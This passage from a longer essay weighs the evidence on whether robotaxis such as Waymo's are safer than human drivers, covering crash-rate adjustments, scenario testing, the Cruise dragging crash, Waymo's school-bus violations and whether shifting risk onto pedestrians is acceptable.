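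IIHS instead discarded the robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported. This avoids guessing how many human crashes are missing, but someone has to judge each report, and the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to make similar judgements and found that the descriptions often omitted facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. The reports of 512 crashes named a police agency. The model classed 237 of these crashes as unreportable after reading descriptions that never mentioned the police. Anyone who relies on the descriptions may therefore discard too many robotaxi crashes.

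Roads and weather also have to match. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where it drives most. The adjusted human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so errors in this adjustment could matter. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human traffic are yearly averages. Driving late at night is riskier, so this omission could make whichever side drives less at night look safer. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in it.

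Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, Swiss Re also compared them with recent human-driven models. The reductions in claims hardly changed, at 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for injury. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average. Adjusting Waymo's crash data for that difference and dropping the correction for unreported crashes would still leave a reduction of about 67 per cent in injury crashes.

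Robotaxis often drive empty, with no passenger to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 per cent of those involving human-driven ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82 per cent reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag makes it very unlikely that empty seats explain most of the improvement.

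Empty driving makes the choice of unit matter again. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles driven with a passenger, twice the published rate but still about a third of the human rate.

The total also combines every version of the software Waymo has used without a driver. Waymo had driven 170.7 million of these miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026, which gives recent versions more weight. Combining versions is less of a problem for injuries than for deaths, because a release as dangerous as human drivers would soon stand out. At its 2026 pace, Waymo drives almost 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would normally have two or three. For deaths, a strict assessor would have to start counting again after every major update,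 and would never collect enough miles to reach a conclusion.

The most basic weakness is that the companies supply the data. American regulators can investigate a false crash report, but they do not require operators to report how far their vehicles drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. A company with a poor record has little reason to do the same. Reports can also be false. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had misled the federal regulator about a crash in which its car dragged an injured pedestrian.

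Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 0.18 times the human average. To cancel that reduction, all these biases together would have to make human drivers look 5.6 times as dangerous as they are, which is hard to believe. The evidence that Waymo injures fewer people than the average driver is therefore strong. The evidence that it beats a stricter baseline, such as the careful driver, is weaker. The ratio of 0.18 is only slightly below STRMTG's factor of 0.2, its interval extends to 0.21, and without the correction for unreported crashes it would be 0.26.

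### Alternatives to counting crashes

Engineers can estimate the risk before a vehicle carries anyone by testing it in many traffic situations. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how a method that a United Nations working party is developing would do this. Engineers collect scenarios from accident records and everyday driving, and estimate how often each occurs. They then simulate the vehicle's response to estimate how likely a crash is and how badly it would hurt people. They multiply these figures for each scenario and add the results to estimate the total risk, which an authority can compare with that of human drivers or an earlier system.

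Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 kilometres, one such manoeuvre in 10,000 leads to a crash, and one crash in 100 kills someone. This scenario contributes 0.1 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, or 8 per cent of the French target for ordinary roads. If the simulation understated the probability of a crash by a factor of ten, the true contribution would be 79 per cent of the target. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want engineers to validate the simulation and its models, with physical tests as a check.

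Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. The number of possible situations is virtually infinite, and one that nobody has recorded adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. European projects are connecting separate scenario databases and developing measures of how well they cover the conditions in which a vehicle will drive. Better coverage makes omissions less likely but cannot rule them out. The comparison also lacks a complete definition of a careful driver. Researchers have tried rating drivers' competence with mathematical rules, but the example Op den Camp and de Gelder describe covers only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a motorway.

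Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software could prevent many of the crashes human drivers have. But the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any that only a machine would cause.

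A hazard-by-hazard argument, such as the French explicit risk analysis, can include crashes of this kind. It also covers failures that become dangerous only after someone else's mistake. In one of STRMTG's examples, the shuttle fails to avoid a driver who has run a red light.

This method does not establish whether the list of hazards is complete or whether the failure rates are right for the new vehicle. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, warns that a rate measured in one set of conditions may not apply in another. For example, electronics might work reliably in a laboratory for years but fail immediately beside a railway's high-voltage supply. He adds that engineers have never used probabilities to model systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or process. Safety standards instead prescribe measures, such as reviews and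 testing, that experts have compiled from experience.

Schäbe writes about hardware, but the difficulty is probably greater with software that learned to drive from data. A thorough hazard analysis may show that the developer took great care without showing that the vehicle meets a numerical target.

Staged deployment limits the harm while the operator gathers evidence. Suppose a city allows 100 robotaxis, each driving 80,000 kilometres a year, and they are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. If human drivers have accidents at French rates, the robotaxis would cause about one fatal accident every two years. They would also cause about 29 injury accidents a year instead of three, so the operator would probably notice the problem within months and could withdraw them. Waymo expanded in stages. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then reached San Francisco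 in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Combining the methods seems the best answer to the dispute over proof. Scenario tests and hazard analysis can justify putting a small fleet on the road, and crash counts can then justify enlarging it. The regulator approves the first cars without proof that they are safe enough, but with good reason to expect it. A good record with 100 cars is still little evidence about rare accidents, and it only partly carries over to a new city, as the uncertain IIHS result for Austin suggests.

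### What would settle the question

More driving could settle whether robotaxis kill fewer people than the average human driver. If their true death rate were 80 per cent lower, a fleet that had driven about 580 million miles would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that it was safer. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. Regulators would also need to make every operator report its mileage, and to let independent researchers check crash reports against police and insurance records. Showing that robotaxis meet the French target would take billions of kilometres more.

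There is no such record for rare AI catastrophes. Ten years without one would rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the risk was below Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe, and the risk from AI systems would have to stay the same throughout. A hundred robotaxis can gather a century of experience in a year, but a catastrophe that affects everyone can be observed in only one world, so that experience builds up one year at a time.

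Vehicles also have minor crashes, which are common enough to count and are related to serious crashes in ways engineers partly understand. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach might one day be used in a similar way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe. The laboratory trial with novices could not establish even how much language models helped the novices.

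Deliberate attacks are difficult to describe with a failure rate. Schäbe cites a hacker's attack as a case where the concept of probability fails because the conditions for using it no longer hold. An attacker looks for the weak point, so a system that has served a million ordinary users safely may fail against the first person who understands its flaw. AI developers can still use scenario tests, hazard analysis and staged release, but for rare catastrophes they have no equivalent of the crash counts that robotaxi developers can later use to correct mistakes in their testing.

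## Is matching the average enough for the people exposed?

Crash counts can show that automated vehicles hurt fewer people in total, but not whether a lower total is enough. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi gets no protection from its airbags, and she may be in more danger than before if it drives less carefully around her than people do. People disagree about whether a large enough fall in deaths could ever justify that added danger.

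### Fewer deaths, but more among pedestrians

Suppose traffic kills 100 people a year in a city of a million, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Automated cars then replace human drivers, and the total falls to 80 deaths a year, but 35 of the dead are now pedestrians. Everyone in the city walks about the same distance, and 800,000 people also travel by car.

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
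| Deaths in cars | 80 | 45 |
| Deaths on foot | 20 | 35 |
| All deaths | 100 | 80 |
| Yearly risk for someone who rides and walks, per million | 120 | 91 |
| Yearly risk for someone who only walks, per million | 20 | 35 |

People who travel by car are about a quarter safer, even counting the extra danger when they walk. The 200,000 who only walk face 75 per cent more risk. They are still safer than the people who travel by car, but they can complain that their risk has risen for other people's benefit.

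The automated cars have a positive risk balance, so a regulator who looked only at that would approve them, but one who gave extra weight to pedestrians might not. If a pedestrian's death counted twice as much as a passenger's, the 35 lives saved in cars would still outweigh the 15 pedestrian lives lost, but not if it counted three times as much.

Koopman thinks any such weighting is a mistake, because it lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. He would set a separate minimum for each concern, including one that rules out any substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group. An example from the traffic researcher Noah Goodall suggests that many people reason this way. He wrote that an automated vehicle might be unacceptable if it killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that trade by weighting would mean counting one pedestrian's life as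 worth more than ten occupants' lives, which hardly anyone would defend. The objection makes more sense as a limit on the risk one group may impose on another.

Such a limit can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose engineers could bring pedestrian deaths back down to 20 by making the cars brake earlier, but the extra rear-end crashes raised deaths in cars from 45 to 65, for a total of 85 instead of 80. Koopman would choose the second design, and he accepts that meeting his other conditions may mean saving "not-quite-as-many lives". Someone who cared most about the total would choose the first. Both would accept the second design in place of human drivers, but Koopman would reject the first because it puts pedestrians in more danger than before.

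Design choices that look harmless can also shift risk from one group to another. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent for an automated vehicle that moves within its lane away from a large truck and towards a small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. If poorer people tend to own the small cars, they would bear more risk for a safety improvement that mostly benefits others.

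Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger for pedestrians than overall, so its record gives no sign that risk has shifted towards them. Crash counts for each group can therefore show whether risk has shifted, at least for injuries. Legislators have to decide whether any group may be made worse off. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk. But the EU's approval rules refer to overall risk, and France's ban on offsetting collective risk does not cover trade-offs between passengers and pedestrians.

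### Why a good average may not excuse bad driving

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, raise a second objection, which applies even if no group is worse off. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that a computer driver should meet the same standard of care as a human one. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and hits someone. Courts may consider his record when setting the penalty, but not when deciding whether he did wrong. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer whose cars halve road deaths should still answer for a death that any careful driver would have prevented.

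This is convincing as a rule about liability but less so as a rule about approval, because a manufacturer can compensate the victims of its mistakes while its cars stay on the road and save other people. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving to be vanishingly rare before they would call a system acceptably safe. That conclusion also depends on a prediction about public opinion, which may well be right, that people will not tolerate machines that make mistakes a competent driver would not.

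Koopman and Widen also warn that a good average may come from something other than the computer's driving. New cars often have automatic emergency braking, and old ones often lack it. If the brakes prevent many crashes and the computer driver causes a few extra, the car can still crash less often than the average vehicle, even though it would be safer with a person at the wheel. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than with it off. That feature needed a human supervisor, so the figure does not apply to robotaxis, but comparing them with human drivers in equally modern cars would reveal any similar problem.

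### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The woman, who was crossing against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, and she ended up in the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a collision, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

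It is uncertain whether a careful driver would have avoided the first impact. The robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but that was only 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the investigators thought a reasonable person could not have reacted that fast. But a careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing someone stranded in the next lane. The robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. There is much less doubt about the dragging. The investigators acknowledged that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

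California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Fortune (2024) reported that the state's regulators considered the cars a danger to public safety. Koopman thinks Cruise eventually had to stop mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, not because of the crash itself. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and ordered Cruise to report its mileage and traffic violations. Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars. Claims Journal (2024) reported that in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

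General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis* reported that NHTSA then closed its investigation because none of the cars were still on public roads. The agency had found that the cars tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five collisions it examined.

Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road after the crash by pointing to its overall safety record, which is the kind of excuse Koopman and Widen reject. But Chen and Shladover found that Cruise crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers, so the company probably didn't match the average either. The case is good evidence that a regulator needs honest reports, but it doesn't show what to do about a company with a good average and a dangerous habit.

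### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's failures to stop for school buses are a better test, because its average is good. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, since children may be about to cross the road. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 times that a Waymo drove past anyway, once while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles, but the violations continued. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had counted nine, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

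*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, and that Waymo's chief safety officer was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, examined one incident in detail. According to its preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

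On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

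American school transport officials estimate that human drivers also illegally pass school buses around 40 million times a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 12 violations per million miles. Waymo's 23 violations in Austin would match this rate if its cars had driven just under 2 million miles there in the same months, which is plausible. The comparison is very rough, because the national figure is extrapolated from surveys of bus drivers, and Austin has its own traffic and cameras. But those cameras also record human drivers, so the district could compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus per encounter.

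NHTSA does not need that comparison to act, because it looks for specific defects and has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). American practice therefore already follows part of their argument, and here there is a good reason for it that does not depend on blame. One software update can correct thousands of robotaxis, but no single fix can correct 40 million careless decisions by human drivers. A robotaxi defect that is no worse than average human driving may therefore still be much easier to fix.

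It is harder to say whether the cars should stop running until the defect is fixed. The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars, while the school bus violations had injured nobody. That is a strong argument against a long suspension, although Waymo's advantage in Austin is uncertain.

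A human driver who passed 23 school buses would probably lose his licence. But Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, roughly 400 times what an American might drive in a lifetime. Koopman acknowledges that licence penalties are difficult to apply to thousands of vehicles with the same driver. Treating the fleet as one person would punish Waymo for its size, while treating each car separately would make a systematic fault look like isolated lapses.

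In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that by its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Koopman objects to such models because they start only when the danger becomes visible, and a careful driver might already have slowed down among children. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robotaxi that started braking at the same point from about 16 miles an hour would have stopped just short of her. By the same calculation, Waymo's model driver could have stopped in time only from about 10 miles an hour or less. NHTSA's separate investigation of this crash covers how the cars behave near schools, including their speed, and may settle whether 17 miles an hour was reasonable.

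### The case for counting lives first

People who give priority to the number of lives saved can reply that a rule against shifting risk favours those who are easy to identify. In the example at the start of this section, people could name the 35 dead pedestrians but not the 20 people who would have died with human drivers, though those 20 lives matter just as much.

They can also ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Everyone would then prefer 80 deaths to 100. This argument works quite well where people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, as four in five are in the example. It is less persuasive to the 200,000 who know they will only ever be on foot. A city could respond by spending some of the benefit on safer crossings, but unless it does so, they are still worse off.

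Another problem is that testing many groups makes a false alarm likely. Suppose a regulator separately tests 20 groups, such as children, cyclists, road workers and wheelchair users, and allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each test. Even if the new cars harm none of these groups more than human drivers do, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear worse off. A rule against shifted risk therefore needs a short list of groups, chosen before anyone sees the data, and a minimum size for the increase. Koopman refers to a "substantive" increase in his condition but leaves the threshold to be agreed with the people affected.

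These replies count more against a strict ban on shifting risk than against the demand to fix known faults. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should also want Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, provided the repair does not keep safer cars off the road for long.

### What people say they would accept

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerated. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them, such as living with electric power. He also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks, an idea close to MEM.

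On this view, the risk that drivers accept for themselves is a poor guide to how much risk a robotaxi may impose on pedestrians. But the factor of 1,000 cannot be a rule for traffic, because no car, with or without a human driver, would meet it.

Starr assumed that people find existing risks acceptable. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judge how safe each ought to be. The participants considered most of the current risks too high. They would tolerate more risk where the benefit was greater, or where people chose the risk or understood it well. Such a small group of civic activists from one state cannot represent the public, but the study gives good reason to doubt that people find a risk acceptable just because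 they live with it.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about human-driven ones. To be as tolerable as human driving, self-driving cars had to be four to five times safer. For half the respondents to find the risk acceptable, it had to be about 100 times lower than the current risk.

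The lower figure is close to the French factor of five, and to Waymo's injury record, which is 5.6 times better than human drivers'. But Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A company that compared itself with the wrong roads could therefore appear to meet the public's demand even if its cars drove no better than people do.

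Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people would be reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. They attributed this to distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average, both of which proved hard to change.

That belief is partly overconfidence. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88 per cent of a group of American students considered themselves safer than the group's median driver, though at most half could be. But most drivers can have a below-average risk, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the mean. The 95 careful drivers in the earlier example would be right to refuse a car only 10 per cent safer than average. To match them, a car would have to be about twice as safe as the average, so this reasoning explains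 only part of the fourfold or fivefold demand.

The rest may be a considered objection to risks that people cannot control, or it may be distrust that would fade with experience. A survey of people who do not drive would help distinguish these from overconfidence. If they demanded the same margin as drivers, overconfidence in one's own driving could not explain it. The survey should also ask about the trade-off between the safety of passengers and pedestrians, since existing surveys asked about safety in general. Researchers could then see whether respondents changed their answers after discussing the lives at stake on both sides.

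### Whether the status quo deserves any respect

"At least as safe as before" allows a new system to cause as many deaths as the one it replaces. But pedestrians killed by speeding drivers never agreed to that risk. Voters have accepted some of it on their behalf, for instance by tolerating cars that can far exceed the speed limit. However, they mostly voted for roads and convenience, and the victims include children, who could not vote.

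The state already plays a part in human driving, since it licenses the drivers, builds the roads and sets the speed limits. This weakens the argument that a regulator who approves automated cars is responsible for the deaths they cause, while deaths under human drivers merely continue. If the state is responsible for the deaths of the 15 additional pedestrians killed after it approves the new cars, it also seems responsible for the deaths of the 35 additional car occupants killed if it refuses.

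People have a reasonable claim to be warned before their risks change. A parent who has taught a child where to cross the road relies on drivers behaving more or less as they did last year. This is a reason to introduce new vehicles gradually and make their behaviour predictable, but it does not entitle anyone to have the number of deaths, or their division between passengers and pedestrians, stay as it is.

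The status quo is therefore useful mainly as a measurement. If a new system is safer than the old one, that is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not make the remaining deaths acceptable. Surveys and crash counts cannot determine how many deaths are acceptable. To avoid treating today's deaths as a standard worth keeping, a legislature could require the baseline to fall over time, an idea already built into the French target for automated shuttles.
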